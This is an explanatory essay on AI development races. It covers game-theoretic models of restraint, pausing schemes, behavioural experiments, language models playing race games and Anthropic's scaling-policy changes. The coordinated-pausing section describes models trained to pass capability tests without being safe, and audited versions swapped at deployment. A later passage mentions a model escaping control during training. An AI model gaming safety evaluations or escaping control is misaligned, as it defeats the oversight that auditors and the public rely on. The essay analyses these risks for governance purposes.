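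Even a penalty that works perfectly only gets the developers to the choice that is best for the two of them. When both wait, they expect to earn 8.41 together and still run a 1.99% risk of catastrophe. If outsiders' losses from a catastrophe would exceed about 420, and outsiders gained nothing from the models, everyone combined would be better off if neither developer released at all.

### Promises that depend on what a rival does

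A conditional commitment is a promise to act or hold back that applies only if rivals do something specified. A developer risks little by promising to wait if its rival waits, because it is free to rush if the rival refuses.

With a loss of 60, two such promises can be enough, because doubt about the rival was the only reason to rush, and the promises reduce it. Each developer needs to be able to see whether the other is waiting, but no one needs to punish a developer that rushes.

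If the loss is 40, the same promises fail, because a developer does better by rushing even when its rival is certain to wait. The promises then hold only if breaking them carries a penalty or the rival can retaliate later.

Suppose the two developers may face the same choice again, unless a catastrophe happens first. If either breaks the agreement, both rush in every later round. Cheating gains 1.44 now but lowers later payoffs from 4.20 to −2.60, so keeping the promise is worthwhile if the chance of another round is above about 19%. The threat of retaliation is weakest for the most important release, because a system powerful enough to settle the race would leave no later round.

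Fudenberg and Koh work out when a threat of this kind can hold back two firms that develop continuously. Suppose that developing at full speed would raise a firm's profits by 6% a year, that a rival at full speed would lower them by 4%, and that safety research advances at half of full speed. Each firm's profits then grow by 2% a year if both race, and by 1% a year, without danger, if both keep to the pace of safety research. Suppose also that going beyond what safety research supports carries a constant annual risk of disaster.

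- If that risk is below 1%, the extra growth is worth more than the danger, and no promise of lasting restraint will hold.
- If it is between 1% and 3%, both firms prefer joint restraint, but each would race against a rival that always races. They can sustain restraint by promising to keep pace for as long as the other does and to race forever after a breach.
- If it is above 3%, a firm gains by slowing down at least briefly even against a rival that always races, because it gives up only 3% of growth.

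In the middle range, a firm can lose by slowing down alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the leader slows until its rival catches up, but the rival never stops racing. The leader ends up with 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start.

Gan also finds that one lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. If one of three labs slows down slightly, its rivals do the same only if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab would keep without winning. If the prize is smaller, they speed up. A voluntary pledge by all three to follow the common rule would not hold, because each lab in his model chooses its speed only once, so the others cannot respond if it cheats.

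Racing forever after a breach is a severe punishment, and firms might impose it by mistake. A company could misread a rival's new data centre as a secret training run and end an agreement that both sides had kept. The agreement therefore needs a clear definition of a breach and a way to check an accusation before anyone acts on it.

### Giving up one technology in return for others

Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* takes its name from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with peaceful nuclear technology and checks that they are not building weapons. The paper models a similar bargain between two states developing AI, a leader and a laggard. In each period, a state can pay to do research, which may produce a discovery and may also cause an accident that harms both states. Each discovery has some chance of being the breakthrough that ends the race. The winner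 then gets a lasting benefit, and the loser suffers a lasting loss.

Under the pact, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader makes a new discovery, it gives the laggard one of its older ones, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader keeps the breakthrough for itself. If the leader withholds a discovery or the laggard starts research, the pact ends and both go back to what they would have done without it, which is usually to race.

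The leader gains because it is certain to reach the breakthrough first. The laggard gets useful technology that the leader has already tested, without paying for research. Both suffer fewer accidents, because only one of them is experimenting. Whether these gains are large enough depends on the gap between them. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, losing the race is very costly and each discovery has a 10% chance of being the breakthrough.

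| Laggard's distance behind | Would the leader keep the pact? | Would the laggard keep it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 discovery | Yes | No | Race |
| 2 discoveries | Yes | Yes | Pact |
| 3 or more | No | Yes | Race |

A laggard that is one discovery behind has too good a chance of winning to give up, and a leader that is three ahead is so likely to win anyway that it prefers to keep its discoveries to itself. Under other settings, a pact works across a wider range of gaps. If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a large gap always prevents a race, because a laggard that is far enough behind either stops on its own or accepts a pact.

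Higher stakes can make the pact easier to reach. If the penalty for losing falls from 4 to 1 in the same example, the pact fails whatever the gap between leader and laggard. The laggard would accept it, but the leader no longer fears a race enough to share anything.

The leader could offer money instead of technology, but its lead would grow while it paid, until the laggard was too far behind to threaten it and the leader had no reason to keep paying. A laggard that foresees this will start racing before it happens, so the two may never reach a deal. Sharing technology avoids this problem by keeping the laggard close enough to retaliate. In some cases, however, only payments work.

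The pact does not require each side to see everything the other does. If the laggard can do research in secret, the pact still holds when the breakthrough is far off or accidents are frequent and harmful, because the laggard then stands to lose more from secret research than it is likely to gain. If the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, the leader can share one at fixed intervals. This version can collapse through bad luck, because a leader that goes a long time without a discovery may run out of things to share, and the laggard cannot distinguish that from cheating.

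The history of the Non-Proliferation Treaty gives the idea some support. The first American and Soviet draft offered other countries nothing in return for giving up nuclear weapons. Several countries that American intelligence thought could build a bomb within a decade objected, and the final 1968 text guaranteed access to peaceful nuclear technology. But the evidence on whether such help prevents proliferation is mixed. *The IAEA Solution* cites studies finding that countries receiving civilian nuclear assistance are more likely to seek weapons, although one of them also finds that joining the treaty makes a country less likely to start a weapons programme.

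The pact would improve AI safety less than its success in the model suggests. It stops the laggard's research but does not slow the leader or make it more careful. With only one state experimenting, the expected harm from accidents halves. The model also has only two players, whereas a third developer could take the laggard's place. If the two sides were companies, the laggard would be leaving a market in return for its rival's technology, which competition authorities might treat as dividing up the market.

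Gan considers a much more complete form of sharing, in which every lab publishes all its capability findings at once. No lab can then get ahead, so the contest disappears. Each lab's research also advances every other lab, so a lab that speeds up bears the full danger it creates. In Gan's model, the labs slow down to the pace of the common rule without enforcement.

That result holds only if labs publish all their findings immediately. A lab that delayed publication by a few months would gain a head start of that length, and keeping research private would bring back the race. Someone would therefore have to check that labs were holding nothing back, which may be as hard as checking their speed. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, who could read the published findings. Terrorists could also read and misuse them.

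### Pausing when a model fails a test

The rules so far depend on what rivals do. Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated pausing*, propose that developers stop when a test finds a dangerous capability, such as skill at designing biological weapons or breaking into computer systems. The scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside experts test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops developing and deploying similar models, restricts access to those it has already released and holds back related research.
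3. The other developers learn of the failure, from the developer, a public announcement or a third party, and take the same measures for their own similar models.
4. The developer secures the failed model against theft, works out why it failed and adds safeguards. The others add safeguards where they need them.
5. Work resumes when the models meet a safety threshold, which could be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

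The scheme could be voluntary or compulsory, and Alaga and Schuett describe four versions.

| Version | Who runs the tests | Who checks that developers pause | Who decides when they can resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers or outside testers | Nobody officially; the public and whistleblowers apply pressure | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | An outside auditor | The other developers, with penalties set by contract | The developers together |
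| Shared auditor | One auditor for all | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | An outside auditor | A regulator | The regulator |

They favour a shared auditor in the near term and a legal requirement eventually. With a contract alone, a developer could pay the penalty and continue if it decided that continuing was worth more.

In the two-developer game, both developers learn from a failed test, at about the same time, that the danger is greater than they thought. If the news is bad enough to turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, each will want to pause as long as the other does, and they may need only a trusted auditor. If each still does better by rushing, a voluntary pause will fail just when it is needed. Until a test fails, the scheme does nothing to slow the race.

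Alaga and Schuett leave the most important details open, including how dangerous a capability has to be and which models count as similar. The threshold is hard to set because one failed test stops every developer. Suppose five developers each test a model four times a year, and each test has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one needless pause a year is then 64%. Keeping that below 10% would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.5% per test, and a test that seldom gives false alarms may miss more real dangers.

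Developers could also manipulate the tests. A company could train its model to pass them without making the model safe, or deploy a different version from the one the auditor examined. A leading company might trigger a pause to hold back its rivals, and if auditors use different tests, a trailing company might trigger a pause to catch up. Secret test questions, protection for whistleblowers and checks that the deployed model matches the audited one would make such manipulation harder.

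A pause might also let progress accumulate instead of preventing it. If developers keep improving their methods on small models, capability could jump when large training runs resume. Some safety research also makes models more capable. The pause therefore has to cover capability research as well as release, which requires developers to give up more and makes compliance much harder to check.

### Adopting a technology gradually

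A planner can also limit where people use a new technology. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy whose industries can each switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, in which case some industries that have adopted it will be unable to switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools, for example, might be unable to remove chatbots after learning that they harm students.

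In their numerical example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming. If one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average, and half of the industries using the technology then cannot stop using it. The harm is between one and five times an industry's output. Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance that one is still to come, from 20% at the start to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40.

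The planner starts with the industries where the potential harm is smallest and adds others as confidence grows. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, compared with 2% for the old one, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%. The first industries adopt the faster-improving technology sooner, after about 9 years instead of 18 by Acemoglu and Lensman's formula, but the most dangerous industries wait longer.

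A better technology can justify a slower rollout for two reasons. Its harms grow with its abilities, so being stuck with it after a disaster is worse. And when most of its benefits lie far in the future, a delay of a few years loses only a small part of them. This holds only if the harm exceeds what the technology produces. If the harm is smaller, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

Companies in the model adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the harm, and they may also adopt it in the wrong order. For example, social media companies could be among the first to adopt technology that produces disinformation, because it is profitable for them even if it is very damaging to democracy. A tax on use can correct both problems if the government sets a separate rate for each industry. Suppose that companies bear only the square root of the social harm, as in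 one of Acemoglu and Lensman's examples, with both measured in multiples of output. In the slower-growth case, the tax would start at 21% of output in an industry where the harm is twice output, and at 99% where it is five times output.

The government would have to know the potential harm in each industry to set these rates. A single tax rate needs less information but cannot change the order in which industries adopt the technology. The government could instead ban the technology in the most dangerous industries until a set date and let the others choose freely, which Acemoglu and Lensman call a regulatory sandbox.

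Limiting how widely AI is used suits harms that appear through use and that society can survive. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger as time passes, regardless of how many industries have adopted the technology. But several safe years with today's models may reveal little about a much more capable successor. Limiting use also does nothing about a model that escapes control during training.

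### Delay, outsiders and collusion

All these rules delay benefits, which may include saving lives. In Jones's optimistic case, AI halves a death rate of 1% a year, so a one-year delay would lead to the deaths of an additional 0.5% of the population. Counting only the lives of people alive today, the delay would have to reduce the risk of extinction by about half a percentage point to be worthwhile. This threshold may be too high, because many of those who died during the delay would be old, and extinction would also prevent all future generations.

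By this measure, Gan's common rule is easily worthwhile. The 51-month delay would mean losing about 2% of the population, but the rule reduces the risk of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. If the rule could delay the end of the takeoff period by at most a year, the risk would still fall from 75% to 47%. But these reductions are large because Gan started from a very high risk. If the risk without a rule were 2%, even eliminating that risk would barely justify a four-year delay.

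Developers that have not joined an agreement limit how long its rules can last. If one of them is six months behind and keeps up its speed, it takes the lead after a six-month pause. The others must then resume or accept whatever risks it takes. Alaga and Schuett thought in 2023 that fears of Chinese companies catching up were overblown, because pauses would be short, American export controls limited the supply of chips, and Chinese companies had less incentive to build frontier models. The last reason has not held up, since by late 2026 Chinese companies were making the best models with openly available weights, some months behind the leading American ones. Short pauses are still possible with a gap of that size, but a slowdown lasting years would need China to take part.

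An agreement to slow down could also benefit companies at their customers' expense. Fudenberg and Koh note critics' warnings that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits. The models are little help in settling this, because in many of them, including Gan's, rules are evaluated by the companies' joint payoff, the same criterion a cartel would use.

A cartel usually sells less in order to charge more, but slowing research need not reduce sales or raise prices. In Gan's model, customers get 45% of the labs' compute during the race and about 95% under the common rule, so they would have more access to existing models while they waited longer for better ones. The danger to customers is that companies could use the same agreement to fix prices or keep out new competitors. A rule would be harder to abuse if it covered only dangerous training and release,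 left prices and existing services alone, and let an independent body decide when the restrictions end.

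## Experiments, role-play exercises and simulations

Whether developers would keep to an agreed rule depends on how people behave when holding back means giving something up and a rival may not do the same. The evidence comes from students, online volunteers, people playing roles and language models, because nobody can run a controlled experiment on the real decisions of frontier developers.

### Groups that must reach a target together

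In a collective-risk game, the members of a group must jointly pay in a target sum or risk losing whatever money they have left. Milinski and colleagues introduced the game in 2008 to study climate negotiations. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes their design, in which six players each received €40 and paid €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, they kept the rest of their money. Otherwise they lost it with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the treatment.

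A player who contributes an equal share of the target pays €20 and keeps €20. If nobody pays, each player keeps €4 on average when the probability of loss is 90%, €20 when it is 50% and €36 when it is 10%. Paying is therefore clearly worthwhile only at 90%, and groups facing the lower probabilities generally missed the target.

When the risk of loss was 90%, only five of ten groups reached the target, according to the news agency IPS. That is a poor result, because nobody gained by letting the group fail. If the other five players have paid €100 between them, the sixth keeps €20 by paying the last €20 and can expect to keep only €4 on average by paying nothing. But each player would rather somebody else paid, and IPS reports that some stopped contributing partway through, hoping the others would make up the difference. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*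 notes that most of Milinski's groups missed by a small margin. This is the worst way to fail, because they paid nearly the whole cost of safety and still faced the danger.

Players in that game knew how much their group had to contribute. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested what happens when players don't know this. In the experiment, 400 German students played in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten at €1 each, and each chip bought paid every group member €0.05. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, each member lost a further sum. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged individual contributions, but neither the target nor the pledges were binding.

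In the basic treatment, the threshold was 150 chips and the loss was €15. In the other treatments, after the students had made their purchases, a spinning wheel set the loss between €10 and €20, the threshold between 100 and 200 chips, or both.

| What players did not know | Groups that avoided the loss | Average group pledge | Average group purchase | Players who bought less than they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
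| Nothing | 8 of 10 | 147 chips | 151 chips | 2% |
| Size of the loss | 10 of 10 | 144 chips | 156 chips | 2% |
| Threshold | 0 of 10 | 158 chips | 77 chips | 82% |
| Both | 0 of 10 | 155 chips | 80 chips | 75% |

The payoffs explain the collapse. With a known threshold of 150, a student's fair share of 15 chips costs €6, and a student who withholds it when everyone else has bought theirs loses €15. When the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, each chip beyond the hundredth lowers the chance of the loss by only one percentage point. That chip costs €1 and is worth €2 to the group, but only €0.20 to the buyer (€0.15 from the lower risk plus the usual €0.05). Uncertainty about the threshold therefore turned an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, even though every student would have ended up with €30 if all had bought the maximum and only about €16 if nobody had bought anything.

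A small amount of uncertainty does less harm. In a follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg predicted that groups would succeed if the range of uncertainty was below a dividing line and fail if it was above, and their experiment strongly supported this. With the payoffs of the first experiment, the line falls at a range of about 16 chips, for example from 142 to 158. Nobody can estimate the level at which AI becomes catastrophic nearly that precisely. This is a problem for the kind of restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where two firms advance exactly to a threshold that both can see. Even an uncertain threshold may be better than none, since *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that groups facing one still cooperate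 more than groups facing no threshold.

Of all the laboratory results, this one probably carries over best to companies, because it depends on a calculation that a finance department can do at least as well as a student. Larger stakes would not change the answer if costs and losses grew in proportion. But the equality of the players does not carry over, since the ten students had the same budget and the same share of the loss, whereas AI developers differ greatly in both.

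Some experiments have given players unequal budgets. In one set of games in *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, the six players received between €20 and €60 each, and those with less money made a disproportionate effort. *When Fairness Is Not Enough* also reports disproportionate contributions from the poor. If companies behaved the same way, the richest developer would not carry most of the cost of restraint.

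*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* found that groups did better when players could tell one another how they felt and what they expected. The messages kept cooperative players contributing after the group had fallen behind, but did not change the behaviour of committed free riders. This limits their usefulness when one free rider is enough to cause the catastrophe. Both failures that Barrett and Dannenberg observed with a known threshold happened because a single student bought far less than promised.

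### People in an AI race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tests the evolutionary race models with human players. Unlike collective-risk games, its experiment has a prize for coming first. The researchers recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each played a company racing against one rival. In every round, both players simultaneously chose either safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe development also earned more points immediately: 2.4 against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for safe development.

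From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player in front won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize. Only a winner could then suffer a setback, which wiped out all their points. The probability of a setback was the share of the winner's choices that had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum probability of 10%, 60% or 90%.

The table gives the expected points for a player who makes the same choice in every round, and how often people chose unsafe development after the first round.

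| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival | Both unsafe | Unsafe choices observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 | 56% |

At 10%, two unsafe players do slightly better than two safe ones, so there is no dilemma. At 60% and 90%, a player does best to be safe if the other is safe, and both would be much better off if both were safe. People chose unsafe development just as often at 90% as at 60%, contrary to the preregistered prediction. Players' attitudes to risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict their behaviour.

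A player can mix safe and unsafe actions, and the prize goes entirely to whoever is in front, even by half a step. Against a rival that is always safe, one unsafe choice in a nine-round race wins the prize with only a 10% chance of a setback, even when the maximum chance is 90%. The expected payoff is about 99 points, compared with 59 for staying level. The experiment therefore rewards edging ahead at every level of risk, so unsafe choices don't show that people ignored the danger. A market that several companies can share rewards edging ahead much less.

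The rival's previous move best predicted what players did. When the rival had just chosen unsafe development, the odds that a player would choose it were more than twice as high. The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. Among players who had just chosen safety against a safe rival, those further ahead were less likely to choose unsafe development, but this result was barely statistically significant, and only when the analysis included first-round choices. Among players who had just chosen unsafe development against a safe rival, the estimated relationship was the opposite. The analysis was also exploratory, so another experiment needs to confirm these patterns.

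Even the difference between 64% and 56% is uncertain. The researchers added the 10% treatment later, and 69% of its participants came from South Africa, compared with 23% in the 60% treatment and 43% in the 90% treatment. Once the analysis controls for nationality and other characteristics, the differences in later rounds are no longer significant.

The experiment reproduced the temptation to race, but a setback harmed only the player who had taken the risk. It therefore does not show whether people would be more or less careful if a setback also harmed everyone else. A company's board has weeks to consider a release and advisers to work out the odds, so it should make fewer simple mistakes than somebody playing for a few pounds with two minutes per decision. It also answers to investors who may want it to match its rivals, a pressure that no participant faced.

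### Role-play with governments and companies

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing exercise in which teams represent the American and Chinese governments and large technology companies. They negotiate, invest in AI research and take actions that they can keep secret. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues ran 43 games between 2020 and 2024, usually with 8 to 12 players, and describe them in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024). The groups came from universities, think tanks, insurance companies, training courses and, in four games, AI companies. In at least ten games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance.

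Teams agreed to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly in only a few games. In those games, the facilitator could secretly ask each team whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with substantial research capacity chose to cheat. Company teams spent much of their time telling governments how important safety was while giving it low priority in their own research. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI the option of delaying because of safety concerns, but no team ever took it.

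That last result is striking because many of the players knew and cared about AI risk, but the game's rules probably contributed to it. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI on the final turn, when a team that waited would have no later chance to win, whereas companies do not know which release will be their last chance. Some teams did pause earlier, before anyone had reached that level, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that this often led to better outcomes.

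Players in the exercise also made moves that the race models leave out. Theft of model weights or research secrets was among the most common events. The team in second place often launched a cyber or military attack to stop the leader from deploying, even when the leader had been careful about safety, because it feared living under a rival's system. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, a desperate laggard gambles on a technology it barely understands, but in these games it could attack the leader instead. A leader that paused would therefore need good security as well as a promise from the laggard.

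Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that good outcomes almost always required coordination between competitors, and recommend binding agreements with technical checks on compliance. They also came to think that changing the incentives of governments and companies matters more than giving them information.

The games are better evidence of what could happen than of how often it would. The same three people helped design the game, ran it, judged the results of players' actions and interpreted the outcomes. They had written records for only 17 of the 43 games and do not report how many agreements or betrayals occurred. They also built some of their assumptions into the rules, including that companies outpace governments unless governments act early. But this is the only design in which companies deal with governments, negotiate at length and hide what they are doing. Two or three people arguing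 about what to do also resemble a company board more than one person at a screen does, though the players are not risking their jobs or fortunes.

### Language models as players

Researchers have begun to use language models in place of people because the models are cheap enough to run through thousands of games. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) repeated the race experiment, previously run with people, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They also told some of the models that the executive each represented was either cautious or fond of risk.

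| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds | Increase from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking description |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 51 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 61 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 82 points |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 98 points |
| People | 56% | Not applicable |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% | 63 points |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% | Not tested |

A researcher could therefore find that AI developers are careful or reckless depending only on the choice of model or an added sentence in the prompt. GPT-5.4-nano came within two percentage points of the human average, but people responded mainly to what their rival had just done, which had little influence on GPT-5.4-nano. Claude Opus 5 responded most clearly to the risk level, choosing unsafe development almost always when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high.

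People also varied much more. Pham and colleagues sorted the opening rounds into eleven common patterns of play. Human players showed all eleven, while every Claude Opus 5 game fit one of two. This matters if the most reckless developer determines the outcome, because in a simulation with several copies of one model, either all of the developers or none of them may be reckless.

Some of the models' choices may not reflect an understanding of the game. Pham and colleagues tested one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, in detail. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. When they replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q, the story told around the game affected the model's choices only when P stood for "safe". More capable models may well do better,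 but Pham and colleagues did not test them in the same detail.

They also ran races with three, four and five players. The race models generally predict more danger with more competitors, but GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. This is weak evidence against the prediction because the payoffs in each round and the prompt length also changed with the number of players.

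Other simulations give language models a wider range of roles. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), models play regulators, developers and users, and their choices do not always match game-theoretic predictions. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) adds commentators who investigate developers' claims. Its prompt includes the statement that a cautious developer "potentially falls behind competitors", so the instructions already contain the idea of a race. In the race experiment, a description of an executive strongly changed how the models played, so wording like this could account for much of what such a simulation finds.

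These studies are poor evidence about how human executives would behave, but they may become direct evidence about how companies' AI advisers would behave. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* raises the possibility that companies will use AI agents to help draft governance guidelines. If a company tells its AI adviser that it is a bold competitor, the large effects of these descriptions suggest that the company will get bold advice regardless of the risk.

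### Promises, monitoring and penalties

The students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment behaved much as the two-developer game predicts. Almost all of them kept their unenforced pledges when contributing was in their interest as long as the others contributed too, and most broke them when contributing was not in their interest even if the others did.

The experiments provide much less evidence on whether rivals should see each other's capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues and Emery-Xu and colleagues predict that seeing them can make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on how decisive a lead is. In the human race experiment, both players always saw each other's position and past moves. The language models also saw this information in every round. Testing the prediction would require comparing players who can see their rival's progress with players who cannot, while varying how much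 the prize depends on a small lead.

People in the race experiment responded to their rival's last move, as a threat of retaliation relies on them to do. But many chose unsafe development in the first round, before there was anything to retaliate against, and their rivals tended to follow. Monitoring may work better if developers first agree to be safe, which the players had no way of doing.

None of these laboratory experiments included a penalty for breaking a promise. Barrett and Dannenberg point instead to the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, which restricted trade with countries that stayed out. If a country loses more from those restrictions than it gains by free riding, it will want to join as long as others do. Games of Intelligence Rising cannot test whether verification works, because the facilitator made cheating harder when the players had put more effort into verification.

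## What developers' own safety policies say about rivals

Frontier developers publish safety policies that describe which dangers they test for and what they will do if a model proves dangerous. Several also describe what the company will do if a rival is less or more careful than it is. These clauses are the closest thing to a public statement of how each developer plans to respond to the others. But companies also write them for regulators, customers and job applicants, and can change them without a rival's consent.

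### From a promise to pause to a plan that depends on rivals

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause training if a model reached a certain level of capability, such as giving serious help with a biological weapon, before matching safeguards were in place. The policy allowed an exception for extreme emergencies, which would almost certainly not have covered competition from a careless commercial rival. If, for example, a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help to stop it, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions after consulting governments.

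Version 2 of Anthropic's policy, from October 2024, widened the exception that let the company lower its own safeguards. Anthropic could now do so if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of the capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards and in a way that put the world at serious risk. In return, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. The reasoning was that Anthropic's models would add little to a danger that already existed, which is an argument from marginal risk that every developer can make at once.

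Anthropic's main promise was still in place in May 2025, when the summary of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable.

Anthropic gave up that promise in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that society should care about the total risk from all developers, and that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not happened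 yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

If one developer paused alone, the world could become less safe, depending on how rivals responded. Anthropic does not estimate that response. In Gan's model, rivals may slow down slightly or speed up, depending on the size of the prize. If each developer's models carry an independent risk, a pause also removes one source of danger, and the harm from lost safety research would have to outweigh that benefit.

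The two sets of measures differ most for AI that can automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that any developer with such a system make a strong argument that:

- even a hostile state could not steal it or use it to cause a catastrophe;
- no insider, including the chief executive, could do so either;
- the system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe on its own.

Anthropic's own plan includes ambitious security research, complete logs of AI development, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and public reports. The plan mostly lists work the company will do, whereas the recommendations describe what that work must achieve.

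The recommended level of security also depends on what rivals do. Developers that follow a common safety regime would not have to protect their models from theft by one another, so an agreement could make safety cheaper as well as more common. The race models do not include this benefit.

When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change: its tests for dangerous capabilities had produced ambiguous results, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. The test results were ambiguous in biology, for example. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. Laboratory trials might have shown whether the risk was high, but they took so long that more powerful models were available before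 the trials finished.

Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but its uncertainty about the threshold weakened its case. Uncertainty about a threshold also undermined cooperation among the students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments.

### Three competitor scenarios

In an appendix to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic makes promises that depend on what rivals do. This version took effect on 8 July. It was still the latest in early November, according to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). The first two promises concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that Anthropic concludes have crossed its threshold for automating AI research.

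| Scenario | Trigger | Evidence needed | Does Anthropic promise to delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and no competitor soon will | Clear evidence about competitors' progress | Yes, until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can argue strongly that the risk is contained | Strong evidence about all of them | Yes, until its own protections are at least as good as theirs |
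| General upleveling | A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt for the same cost or less | Strong evidence about the safeguard | No, but it will make a significant effort to match it |

In the first scenario, Anthropic would use its lead to work on safety, much as the leader does in the Armstrong model when capabilities are public, but the promise lasts only as long as the lead. If Anthropic were three months ahead and needed five months to contain the risk, it would delay for at most three months and could then proceed with the work unfinished, no matter how careless the rival that had caught up was. The policy does not define a "significant" lead, so the delay could end sooner.

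The second scenario is a conditional commitment, which can work in an assurance game. It is hard to trigger because it requires strong evidence that every relevant competitor meets the standard, so a single careless company releases Anthropic from the promise. If there were four competitors, and each had an independent 80% chance of meeting the standard, the chance that all four would meet it would be only 41%.

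General upleveling is the easiest scenario to trigger, since it applies to existing models and needs only one rival with a better idea. The cost condition limits this scenario. A company that owns its data centres might secure them more cheaply than one that rents, and Anthropic would then have no duty to match that company's security.

A company loses least by delaying in the first two scenarios. If it is far ahead, it loses little by waiting, and if its rivals are all careful, it has less reason to fear that they will rush past it. Askell and colleagues would call the first low exposure and the second high trust. The case that worries most people falls between these two, when rivals are close behind and at least one cannot show that its models are safe. Anthropic does not promise to delay in that case, but says it would "strongly consider" doing so. It also expects to often lack the information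 to tell which scenario applies, and will then use its best judgement.

### The threshold decision of November 2026

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research can be met in two ways. One is for its models to be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" AI capabilities improving twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI, and twice as fast as they ever did for an extended period without it. If capabilities normally improve ninefold a year, for instance, they would have to improve 81-fold, which is two years' progress in one. For this second test, automation must also plausibly explain much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

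Anthropic added the last condition in July. Without it, the company could have crossed the threshold while progress was merely steady, if AI was making up for a slowdown in everything else.

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn, so it had to describe its risks to investors. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared successive versions of its filing. At the start of November, Anthropic said it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed in current models. The day before, it had published a safety assessment of its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which it did not consider to have met the threshold, though it called this uncertain.

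Letting expectations count makes sense because the research behind faster progress is already finished by the time test scores show it. A company that waited for the scores would act too late.

It is much less clear that the decision activates the competitor scenarios. The first two apply to highly capable models, but the decision was about Anthropic's overall progress, and the company did not name any model that had crossed the threshold. The first scenario also covers a model that Anthropic will "imminently" develop, which might include its next one. But Zinner notes that the filing does not specify which future models Anthropic means or when it expects them.

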